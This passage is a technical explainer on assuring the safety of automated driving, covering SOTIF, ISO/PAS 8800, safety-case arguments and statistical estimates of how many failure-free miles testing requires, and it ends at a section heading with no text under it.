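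The release decision has three possible outcomes. Full acceptance requires that testing covered the specified uses and known triggering conditions, that the car can reach a low-risk state when necessary, and that testers saw no unintended behaviour that could cause a hazard. If they saw such behaviour, the manufacturer can get conditional acceptance by giving evidence that the risk is reasonable. Otherwise the outcome is rejection. Under the 2022 edition, the manufacturer also watches for problems after release, and engineers return to the analysis if a new one appears.

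### From an accident statistic to a test distance

An annex to the SOTIF standard covers the acceptable rate of false alarms in automatic emergency braking. The system in its example works between 5 and 80 km/h and can brake at up to 0.9 g, a full emergency stop. The hazardous event is braking for more than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need to brake.

Engineers first estimate how often such an event causes a collision. They simulate one car following another at the same speed and make the front car brake. For each run, they draw the gap between the cars and the rear driver's reaction time at random from known distributions. They run the simulation many times and calculate P, the share of runs that end in a collision. P depends on speed, so ISO repeats the calculation for each speed limit.

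Then they turn to traffic statistics. If a country has N cars that each drive K kilometres a year, and A rear-end collisions a year, the average distance between collisions is NK/A. ISO's criterion is that AEB should not expose people to more rear-end collisions than they accept in cars without it. Since only a share P of false alarms ends in a collision, false alarms may be 1/P times as frequent as collisions. Leaving out a safety factor, the required average distance between false alarms is

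D = P × NK/A

ISO calls the safety factor an assurance coefficient and includes it so that the calculated distance is not too short. Without it, false alarms alone could cause as many rear-end collisions as all other causes do now.

NHTSA, the American road safety agency, put the number of police-reported rear-end crashes in 2019 at nearly 2.2 million. Americans drove roughly 5 trillion kilometres that year, which gives one such crash every 2.27 million kilometres. If we assume for illustration that one false alarm in ten causes a collision, D is 227,000 kilometres.

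Testers can show that a car meets this target with the same rule as for failure-free software, using kilometres in place of hours. For 95% confidence, they must drive three times D, or about 680,000 km, without a false alarm. Driving only D without one gives 63% confidence, because a car whose false-alarm rate is exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of getting that far. ISO suggests that the collision model may be conservative enough to make higher confidence unnecessary. It also warns, citing work by Littlewood and Wright, that after an early failure testers may have to drive more than the full distance again.

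Twenty test cars each driving 500 km a day would cover 680,000 km in 68 days, which is feasible for a manufacturer. The distance is short because rear-end collisions are common and most false alarms in this example hurt nobody. Testing whether a driverless car overlooks pedestrians is much harder, because there is no driver to brake when the car misses someone and the tolerable rate of deaths is far lower. If the limit were one fatal collision in 100 million km, the same rule would require 300 million km without a fatal collision, which would take the same twenty cars 82 years.

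An average can also hide a serious weakness. In ISO's sample test plan, snow makes up 5% of the driving, or 34,000 km out of 680,000. Suppose a car brakes for no reason once every 34,000 km in snow and never in other weather. Its overall rate is one false alarm per 680,000 km, which is a third of the target rate, but its rate in snow is almost seven times the target. ISO's condition about particular scenarios should catch this if someone thinks to analyze the snow data separately.

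### Putting probabilities on the causes

The mileage calculation gives a rate for the whole system but doesn't identify causes. For those, ISO refers engineers to established techniques, including a cause tree adapted from the fault tree. Adee argues that the tree's assumptions suit open roads badly: each event either happens or does not, a given combination of causes always produces the effect, and the basic events are independent. Poor light, by contrast, comes in degrees, only sometimes makes a detector miss a car, and often occurs with rain.

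Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and the light is poor 60% of the time when it rains but only 20% of the time otherwise. Overall, the light is poor 24% of the time. An analyst who treats rain and poor light as independent multiplies 10% by 24% and expects them together 2.4% of the time. They actually occur together 6% of the time, so the analyst underestimates the frequency of the hardest combination for the detector by a factor of 2.5.

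A Bayesian network avoids this error. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. Here rain has an arrow to poor light, and both have arrows to missed cars. Say the detector misses 1% of cars in dry weather and good light, 3% in dry weather and poor light, 4% in rain and good light, and 12% in rain and poor light. Weighting each figure by how often its conditions occur gives an overall miss rate of 2.1%. The engineer can also reason backwards from misses to their likely causes. Rain falls 10% of the time but accounts for 41% of the misses, so improving the detector in rain is a good place to start.

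Adee applied the idea to a system that detects vehicles with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. He began with a network based on expert knowledge, in which a missed vehicle could result from weather, reflections, something blocking the view, or the vehicle being only partly in the frame. He estimated the probabilities from labelled recordings, then ran statistical tests on the misses to look for conditions the experts had left out. He found a new triggering condition, traffic density, added it to the network and repeated the analysis.

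This improves on a fixed list because data corrected the experts' judgement. However, traffic density is a common condition that is easy to find in recordings. Adee lists rare events and the supply of labelled data among the limitations of his method, and he accepts that engineers can never rule out being completely ignorant of some conditions on open roads. The probabilities also describe one detector, so engineers would have to estimate them again after retraining it. Adee criticises the standard for having no explicit loop that feeds newly discovered conditions back into the causal analysis.

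### Hazards in parts rated non-critical

Below level A, ISO 26262 has a rating called QM, for "quality management". It applies to parts whose hazards are mild, rare or controllable enough to need no special safety measures. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that a QM part can still cause a SOTIF hazard, especially in learned perception, although some engineers conclude from the rating that it cannot.

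The researchers, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, analyse a function that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. A perception system checks the lane markings and the shape of the road to determine whether the car is inside its ODD. If it wrongly places the car inside the ODD, the driver may let go of the wheel where the car still needs steering. The researchers rated unintended activation QM in their ISO 26262 analysis because the driver remains responsible for the car. Their SOTIF analysis of the same function found a hazard that could cause life-threatening injuries and that a driver could normally, but not always, control.

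Much of the difference comes from how the two standards treat frequency. In the ISO 26262 table, this combination of severity and controllability is QM if the situation is rare and level B if it is common. In a SOTIF analysis, any hazard that could injure someone and cannot generally be controlled calls for a closer look at the remaining risk, however rare the hazard is. This is sensible for a neural network because nobody knows in advance how rare its mistakes will be.

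Abbaspour and colleagues assumed that the remaining risk was above the acceptance criterion and derived a requirement for diverse sensors from that assumption. They did not measure how often the perception system approves the wrong road, so their case demonstrates a gap in the classification but not how dangerous the function is in practice. They also recommend ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 is a separate standard for the safety case of an autonomous product.

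### How large is the unknown area?

The list of triggering conditions comes from experts, earlier projects and recorded driving, so it covers new situations least well. ISO offers a sample checklist with eight categories, such as weather, road shape and nearby vehicles. Choosing one entry from each gives about 22 million combinations, and ISO notes that the checklist is incomplete. Many combinations are harmless or impossible, but engineers still have to decide which few thousand to test. Even one combination, such as a pedestrian crossing a wet road in the evening, covers countless images, and a network may fail on only some of them.

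Nobody can count the scenarios in Area 3, because they are unknown. The closest available measurement is how often test cars encounter a new unsafe scenario. This rate is arguably more useful than a count, since the risk depends on how often cars encounter unsafe scenarios and how much harm follows. But measuring it requires the same long test distances as before, and the result applies to only one version of the software. ISO asks manufacturers to shrink Area 3 as far as they can "with an acceptable level of effort", so when they stop searching depends partly on their budget.

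ISO does not require manufacturers to drive the whole distance on real roads. The 2019 text acknowledges that the required distance can be impractically large and suggests reducing it with simulated kilometres, experience from similar systems, and data on how rarely the hazardous situation occurs. The 2021 draft has a separate section on reducing validation testing. *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary by a study group at the automotive standards association ASAM, supports virtual testing because road tests cannot cover every possible scenario or repeat one exactly. But it criticizes the standard for not explaining how to combine simulation with track tests and real driving, which manufacturers need to know to decide how much a simulated kilometre should count.

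ISO also lets engineers test less when sensors are independent. Suppose a car brakes only when its radar and camera both report an obstacle, and each is wrong in 1 in 10,000 situations. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together in 1 in 100 million, and testers only have to confirm the 1 in 10,000 rate for each sensor, which is much easier. But if just 1% of one sensor's errors share a cause with the other's, both are wrong in about 1 in a million situations, a hundred times as often. ISO tells engineers to account for such dependence, but measuring it would take a great deal of driving.

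These shortcuts are reasonable when good evidence supports their assumptions, as it may for a braking radar with several earlier generations on the road. A new network for driverless cars has much less history. Defenders can fairly say that SOTIF makes manufacturers look for hazards that a search for faults would miss, state how much risk they accept, and keep watching after release. These steps are worthwhile even if the size of Area 3 stays unknown, they can add, because SOTIF was never a way to calculate a failure rate.

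A second edition is under way. The *Road vehicles* project page from DIN, the German standards body, gives 14 October 2025 as the start date. ISO's catalogue entry for the new edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* shows that study of a working draft, an early stage, began on 3 July 2026. The scope listed there is the same as in the 2022 edition.

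## Standards and safety cases for the learned component

The SOTIF procedure gives a manufacturer a risk target for the whole car and a list of conditions that could cause trouble. The engineers who train the pedestrian detector still need to know how well it must perform, which images to collect and when they can stop testing. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, covers that work. It extends ISO 26262 and SOTIF to machine learning and also applies to functions outside SOTIF, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

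In the document's introduction, ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because carmakers use AI in so many ways and the field moves so fast. Each project therefore has to make its own argument that its AI is safe enough.

### From requirements to monitoring

Engineers first work out which standard applies to each part. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) places the trained network under ISO/PAS 8800 and leaves the conventional code that prepares its input under ISO 26262.

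Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine safety requirements for the network from the need for diverse sensors in their hands-off motorway function. The perception system must correctly identify whether the car is inside its operational design domain at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must lose less than 1% of its accuracy when GPS is off by five metres. If its confidence score drops below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start slowing down within 100 milliseconds.

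The researchers chose these figures themselves and call the example a proof of concept. The first requirement can easily mislead. The system computes its score at least five times a second, or at least 180,000 times in ten hours, so 99% accuracy allows at least 1,800 wrong answers. If "one false classification" means one uninterrupted error, the system could meet both limits while being wrong for six minutes in a row. In that time, a car at 100 km/h would travel 10 km on a road where the driver should be steering.

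ISO/PAS 8800 defines a separate lifecycle for data, from specifying a dataset to maintaining it. Engineers trace each safety requirement to requirements on the data and back, and this tracing ends at the data, unlike in flight software. If a detector must recognise children at dusk, for example, somebody has to specify how many such images the dataset needs and who checks the labels.

For verification, Skoglund and colleagues list statistical tests with confidence intervals, tests with noisy inputs, and searches that use the network's gradients to find inputs likely to make it fail. Their example is a network that estimates how full a car battery is. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, a runaway rise in temperature. Because the network outputs a single number, the researchers could apply ISO 26262's existing list of sensor failures, such as a constant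 offset or a stuck reading. A pedestrian detector also has only a few kinds of wrong output, but the scenes that cause them are far more varied than a battery's readings.

When a test reveals an error, engineers estimate its effect on safety and look for a cause in the requirements, the data or the design of the model. Then they choose measures to prevent the error, detect it or limit its consequences. After release, the manufacturer monitors the cars, and any modified model needs new approval before it is used.

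### The form of the argument

A safety case has three basic parts, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) set out in templates for a British defence laboratory. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is the factual material supporting it, and an argument explains why the evidence is enough. "The system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to support, so whoever writes the case breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. Each step needs a side claim, which gives a reason to believe that the narrower claims together establish the broader one.

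A defeater is a stated reason why the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a recording in which the detector misses someone. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for a claim. For example, a reviewer might find that half the people in the test images also appear in the training images.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides argument patterns for machine learning. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that the results of each activity fill in the matching part of the argument. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, find the method labour-intensive and say it does not fully address networks that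 keep learning in service.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) describes UL 4600 as a non-prescriptive framework for evidence-based safety arguments. A company could therefore use AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 or its own method to produce the evidence. ISO/TS 5083 is a broader specification for automated driving systems, with an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them.

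### A small safety case for a pedestrian detector

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) studies a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. Its main safety requirement is that it must never hit a pedestrian while moving. Testing cannot prove that the car will never do this, so a safety case needs to set a tolerable rate of such collisions.

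The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the manufacturer accepts one serious injury in ten million hours of operation, and the car drives at up to 10 km/h. A pedestrian steps into its path once every ten hours. If the detector misses the pedestrian, there is a 50% chance of a collision, and one collision in fifty causes a serious injury. The largest tolerable miss probability p then follows from

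0.1 × p × 0.5 × 0.02 = 10⁻⁷

which gives p = 10⁻⁴, or one missed pedestrian in 10,000.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| **Top claim:** in the approved car parks, the car causes no more than one serious injury to a pedestrian in ten million hours. | The calculation above and the three claims below |
| **Data coverage:** the training and test images cover the people, lighting and obstructions found there. | A survey of the car parks, image counts for each condition, and a second check of the labels |
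| **Measured performance:** the detector misses no more than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians. | 30,000 test encounters without a miss, in car parks that supplied no training images |
| **Runtime limits:** the car stops if the light, visibility or speed leaves the tested range. | Tests in which engineers dim the lights, cover the camera and feed in false speed readings |

The figure of 30,000 encounters comes from the same rule used for failure-free flight hours and gives 95% confidence. The side claim is that the test encounters resemble those the car will meet in service.

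A reviewer visits one of the car parks and raises a defeater by pointing out that shoppers sometimes crouch to pick up bags, whereas everyone in the tests walked upright. The engineers stage 3,000 encounters with crouching people, and the detector misses two. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate for crouching people could be as high as 2.1 in 1,000. If they make up 5% of encounters, they could account for 1.05 misses per 10,000 encounters, which is more than the entire allowance. The evidence therefore no longer supports the top claim, although the claim may still be true.

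The engineers could retrain the network on crouching people, but the 30,000 encounters would then be evidence about a network they no longer use. Lowering the speed limit might take less work, because it makes collisions less harmful without changing the network.

Runtime limits need the same scrutiny. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine theirs by fitting a decision tree to simulation results. One resulting rule puts the car outside its operational design domain when the sun is low and the vehicle's lighting is brighter than about 60 lux. An engineer would want to know whether bright lights confuse the detector or the rule is an accident of the simulated data.

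### Where the threshold comes from

ISO/PAS 8800, AMLAS and UL 4600 do not set a numerical pass mark for the network. ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on choosing metrics and thresholds, but the values depend on the project. AMLAS also leaves them to the developer. Instead of a failure rate derived from the design, a safety case can use test results with stated confidence, records of how the data were collected and checked, error analyses, and an argument that this evidence is sufficient.

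*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025), by engineers at BMW and their co-authors, describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. The paper criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the car's risk target into error rates for its components. The older standards do not explain how to do this at Level 3 and above, where the driver is no longer an immediate backup.

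BMW's framework starts from the same multiplication as the parking example. Engineers use fleet data to estimate how often a scenario occurs, simulation to estimate the chance of a collision, and accident statistics to estimate the chance of injury. They then simulate the whole system many times with randomly drawn conditions and component errors, and compare the resulting injury rate with that of human drivers.

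One of their simplified examples has three sensors, and the car brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians. Treating every miss rate as equally likely beforehand gives estimates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

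Testing the complete system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their framework has a later step for dependent errors. A test with 1,000 encounters could easily miss such errors. If one pedestrian in 10,000 wears something that defeats two of the sensors at once, the failure probability is ten times higher, but the test has a 90% chance of including no such pedestrian.

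### How confident is the argument?

A safety case can contain hundreds of claims, and an assessor needs some way to judge them together. Multiplying their probabilities works badly because splitting an argument into finer steps could make it look much weaker. If a case rests on ten independent claims, each with 95% confidence, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. With a hundred such claims, it is about 0.6%.

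Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 as a stricter way to build and judge safety-case arguments. Engineers may use only five types of reasoning step, such as splitting a claim into parts or calculating a value, and must justify each step with a side claim. They also look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and either answer them or record them as accepted risks. Bloomfield and Rushby call the goal indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

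That goal is demanding for a neural network, since a single strange image can be credible new information. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that calculating confidence is still a research topic, and that assessors will often simply judge whether the remaining doubts matter. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the driverless-software company Wayve, also list measuring confidence as an unsolved problem. They propose a template for checking each phase of development under six headings borrowed from factory quality control, such as people, methods and measurement. The template should help teams notice missing topics, but it cannot show that the evidence under a heading is strong.

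Other researchers account for the network's errors in a probabilistic model that runs in the car. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues simulate a line of vehicles following a human-driven leader. A network reads speed-limit signs while a statistical monitor measures how much each image differs from the training images. A Bayesian network uses the sign, the monitor's result, the distance between vehicles and the quality of the sensors to select one of six safety states. In the worst state, the car stops relying on the network and falls back to simpler cruise control.

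The paper's formula flags an image if any of its three colour channels fails a test at the 1% level, although the text says at one point that all three must fail. Under the formula, between 1% and 3% of ordinary signs would trigger a false alarm. A more basic problem is that the monitor detects unfamiliar images rather than wrong answers, so engineers still have to measure how often the network is wrong when the monitor raises no alarm.

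Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use a Bayesian network, for the pedestrian detector in their parking system. The network combines uncertainty about the data and the model with current conditions such as fog and light to produce a safety estimate and its uncertainty. This lets the safety case account for current conditions, but the estimate is only as reliable as the data on how the detector performs in them.

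### Where the law requires a safety case

Loba and colleagues write that international regulation requires a safety argument for type approval of automated vehicles. Type approval is the official check that a vehicle model must pass before sale in Europe and many other places. American federal law has no such check, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. UL 4600 is a voluntary standard. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves much of the detail of authorisation to later regulations.

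Manufacturers also have a reason to write a safety case where no regulator asks for one. Even a good system will have accidents, and Loba and colleagues expect courts to examine afterwards whether the company had good grounds for thinking the risk was reasonable.

### Tidy arguments and weak evidence

The main objection to safety cases is that a neat diagram can make weak evidence look convincing. The company that wants to sell the car usually writes the case, and its engineers tend to look for evidence that supports it. Chen and colleagues note that the common diagram notations show how an argument fits together but give little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. Teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. Loba and colleagues warn that teams that collect evidence first build the argument around whatever is available, and that this bias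 has already led to serious incidents in aviation and elsewhere.

In 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board, although the fleet had a recently completed safety case. The official inquiry found the safety case full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades.

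Advocates reply that this is a reason to write the argument earlier and challenge it more rigorously. Loba and colleagues want engineers to develop it alongside the car from the concept stage, when they can still change the design in response to a gap in the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend writing a counter-case that tries to prove the system unsafe. Advocates could add that without an explicit argument, the same weak evidence would still exist, but it would be scattered through test reports, where an outsider would have more trouble finding it.

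The reply is persuasive if somebody with enough time, access and independence attacks the argument. In the parking example, a reviewer who read only the table would have found little to criticize. Someone found the problem by going to a car park and watching people pick up their shopping.

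## Estimating a failure rate from miles driven

A manufacturer that cannot calculate how often its driverless car will kill someone can still drive it and count. In the simplest case, every mile carries the same small probability p of a death, each mile is independent of the others, and nobody changes the car during the test. The rule for failure-free software then applies, with miles in place of hours. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than p, the number of miles n that testers must drive without a death is

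n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this rule to American roads. In 2013, 32,719 people died in US crashes, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the rule requires 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

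### Showing that the car is better than a driver

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because even a very good car will eventually have a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that its fatality rate is 20% below human drivers' rate.

Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better car about 43. The standard deviation of a count of 43 is about its square root, 6.6. The gap of 11 deaths is therefore 1.645 standard deviations, just enough for 95% confidence. But about half the time, the safer car will cause more than 43 deaths by chance and fail the test. Raising its chance of passing to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles.

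Proving a small improvement takes many miles because the gap in failure counts grows in proportion to the distance driven, while the random variation grows with its square root. Halving the improvement therefore roughly quadruples the miles needed. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the distances are shorter:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
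|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A company can therefore compare its fleet with human drivers on crashes and injuries long before it can compare deaths. But the human figures for crashes are less reliable because many crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that would put the true rate at 382 per 100 million miles, about twice the reported rate. A test fleet that reports every minor crash would look worse than it is if compared with the reported rate. The human death rate also changes over time, and it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that matched it would have a much higher death rate than human drivers did in 2013.

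Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of a hundred cars would need 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles required to measure a human-level fatality rate to within 20%. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, objected on a mailing list in December 2025 that the fleet size was arbitrary and that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would need only 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered that the study was about whether to allow mass operation. In retrospect, most large airliners have had few accidents, but regulators certifying a new type have to judge whether it will be one of these or one of the rare types that kill many passengers before somebody fixes the design.

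### Starting from a partial belief

By the time a car reaches public roads, its engineers have simulated it, tested it on tracks and perhaps verified a simpler backup system that can bring it to a stop. An assessor can use Bayesian inference to count this work as evidence, but normally has to supply a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of possible failure rates. Few people can justify a prior that detailed, and with hardly any deaths in the record, the details they invent can determine the result.

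Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) asks only for the beliefs an assessor can defend, then uses the worst prior consistent with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version for driverless cars. The assessor makes two statements about the unknown fatality rate X:

Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(X ≥ p_l) = 1

Here ε is the target failure rate, and θ is the assessor's confidence before road testing that the car meets it. No car could have a failure rate below p_l, because tyres and engines would occasionally fail even if the software were perfect. In the main example, ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ (a hundred times safer than human drivers) and p_l is 10⁻¹⁵.

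Suppose the car has driven n miles without a death, and the assessor wants to know how confident to be that X is no higher than the human rate p. The first statement places probability θ somewhere between p_l and ε without specifying where. The least favourable place is ε itself, because among cars that meet the goal, one at ε is the least likely to produce a clean record. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, does the most damage just above p. A car there fails to meet the claim, but it has a better chance of a clean record than any worse car. The worst prior therefore has only two points, and Bayes' theorem gives

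confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for the distance gives, very nearly,

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

where 19 is the odds corresponding to 95%. If θ is 0.9, the car needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If θ is 0.1, it needs 476 million. At even odds, the formula gives 273 million, so the classical calculation requires about as much driving as an assessor would who thought the car equally likely to meet or miss the goal.

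Most of the confidence in the 69-million-mile case comes from the prior. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of driving that far without a death, so passing this test raises the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%. The initial 90% is already a very strong belief, because demonstrating the goal at that confidence by driving alone would take 21 billion miles without a death.

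Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving θ from the track record of similar systems that passed similar checks, with some allowance for doubts about the data. This could work for a simple backup system that does not use machine learning, but there are few comparable driverless cars to learn from. They acknowledge that supporting such strong priors needs more work.

CBI at least prevents an assessor from claiming more than a given belief supports. No amount of failure-free driving justifies claiming a rate below ε, because the assessor gave no reason to expect one. The method is also much more practical for modest targets. For a farm vehicle with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, an assessor with θ = 0.9 needs fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles to claim a rate below one in 1,000.

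### What one death does

After a death, the worst prior puts the probability θ at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵ instead of at ε. A car at that floor would almost never kill anyone, so the death counts heavily against the possibility that the car is good.

For the human-level claim with θ = 0.9, the required distance rises from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion. The result depends on the floor, which nobody can measure. Raising the floor from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² reduces the distance to about 920 million miles.

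Zhao and colleagues give figures for two stricter claims. The table includes two common "neutral" priors: the uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to very low rates.

| Method | Rate below 8.72 × 10⁻⁹, with 43 deaths | Rate below 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, with one death |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 4.97 billion miles | 0.243 billion |
| Uniform prior | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
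| Jeffreys prior | 6.33 billion | 0.948 billion |
| CBI, θ = 0.9 | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

The classical figures are low partly because they are the miles needed to show something easier, that a car with the stated rate is better than human drivers. The other rows give the miles needed to show that the car's rate is below the stated one. The fairest comparison for the one-death CBI figure is with the 186 million miles that CBI requires for the same claim with no deaths. On that comparison, one death multiplies the required distance by about 21.

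The 43-death case also shows that CBI can be pessimistic. Forty-three deaths in 78.9 billion miles is one-twentieth of the human rate, yet the method gives only 95% confidence that the car is 20% better than human drivers. The worst prior includes only two kinds of car, one almost perfect and one with a death rate just above the limit, and neither fits the record well. An assessor who could justify a more detailed belief about the rates in between would need fewer miles.

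### A new city or a new software version

A company that has tested its car in one city will want to count those miles as evidence when it moves to another city or updates the software. Zhao and colleagues provide a way to calculate how much the miles should count if the assessor can supply one more number, φ, the confidence that the car's fatality rate in the new situation is no higher than in the old one.

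The worst prior for the old version, A, and the new version, B, now has three points. Both versions meet the goal with probability θ + φ − 1, and both have failure rates just above the limit with probability 1 − θ. With probability 1 − φ, A is almost perfect but B's failure rate is just above the limit. If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the worst-case confidence in B is zero regardless of the driving record.

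Suppose A has driven 69 million miles without a death and θ is 0.9. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no testing for the human-level claim. With 1% doubt, B needs about 19 million miles without a death, and with 20% doubt it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than A needed from scratch because the assessor had 90% confidence that A met the engineering goal, but believed only that B was probably no worse than A. If the engineers can justify a separate belief about B, they should use it.

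More driving on A helps at first by making it less likely that both versions are bad. But it is no evidence against the possibility that A is almost perfect and B is not. With a 20% doubt, B still requires at least about 160 million miles of driving, however long A's record is.

A very long clean record on A can increase the amount of testing B needs. A car at the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ has a small chance of a death on every mile, so after many billions of clean miles, an almost perfect A explains the record better. In the worst prior, an almost perfect A is paired with a bad B. With a 1% doubt that B is no worse than A, B needs no testing if A has driven between about 93 million and 14 billion clean miles, but beyond that B needs testing again. This result comes from taking the worst case very literally, and few companies will ever have 14 billion clean miles. The more practical difficulty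 is justifying 99% confidence that a retrained network is no worse than the old one, since retraining can introduce new errors.

### Expanding in stages

A company can start with a small fleet and expand it as the evidence grows. In 2022, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed basing each expansion on a conservative estimate of the chance that the fleet will get through its next stretch of driving without a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this as a way to limit the risk early on while safe operation improves the predictions.

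A simplified calculation shows why it can work. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the car is practically incapable of a fatal error and otherwise has no idea of its failure rate. Before the first mile, the other 10% could represent a car that fails at once, so the assessor can guarantee only a 90% chance of completing the first stage. After n miles without a death, such a car has been ruled out, and the worst remaining case is a car that was moderately lucky to get this far. The chance of completing another n miles is now at least 97.4%, and the chance of completing n/10 miles is at least 99.6%. The company can therefore keep the risk of each stage low by keeping the stage short relative to the miles already driven without a death.

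The first passengers and pedestrians still rely on the assessor's initial belief being right. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that companies will have to start with considerable uncertainty. They would allow deployment if the expected level of safety is acceptable, the engineering is rigorous, and the company has a strong safety culture and is committed to learning from operation. They want the company to investigate near misses and fix their causes without waiting for a pattern of crashes.

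A hypothetical test campaign illustrates the uncertainty. It consists of 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded road data and checked against 10 million miles of road tests. If a hundred different dangerous situations each occur on average once in 100 million miles, about 37 of them would be missing from the recorded data, and about 90 would not come up in the road tests. Together, however, the hundred situations would occur once every million miles.

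Some people argue for deploying early because experience on the road will make later cars safer. Strigini mentions another RAND report that recommended rapid adoption for this reason, and points out that the recommendation raises an ethical question about transferring risk between current and future road users. Staged deployment reduces this transfer but does not eliminate it.

### Logs that leave out the type of failure

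Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that checks a driving system's plans and either allows each one or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm by stopping a safe plan, or miss a hazard by allowing a dangerous one. Some logs record that such a monitor failed but not which error it made.

The researchers use the same sort of prior as before, with 90% confidence that the monitor's error rate is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. They count individual decisions without converting them into miles. Leaving out the conversion makes no difference if the monitor has never failed, but it makes an enormous difference after a single failure.

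Suppose the assessor has set a floor only for the total error rate, and the monitor then fails. If the log omits the type of failure, a finite number of further correct decisions will restore the assessor's original confidence. If the log shows that the failure was a false alarm, no number of correct decisions is enough, because the assessor never ruled out that a good monitor makes only one kind of mistake. Under the worst prior, good monitors sometimes miss hazards but never raise false alarms, so a single false alarm proves that this monitor is not good.

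Few engineers would believe that, and the assessor can exclude it by setting a separate floor for each type of error. Recovery is then possible but still slow. If the failure comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, the monitor needs around 10 trillion more to recover, roughly a thousand times as many as one would estimate from the log without error types.

An assessor who applies CBI to the less detailed log may therefore think the claim is as cautious as possible, when a more detailed log would support a much weaker claim. CBI guarantees the lowest confidence only for a given set of data and statistical model, and omitting the failure types changes both. Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result. With two unlabelled failures, for example, the assessor would try two false alarms, two misses, and one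 of each.

### When the miles are not alike

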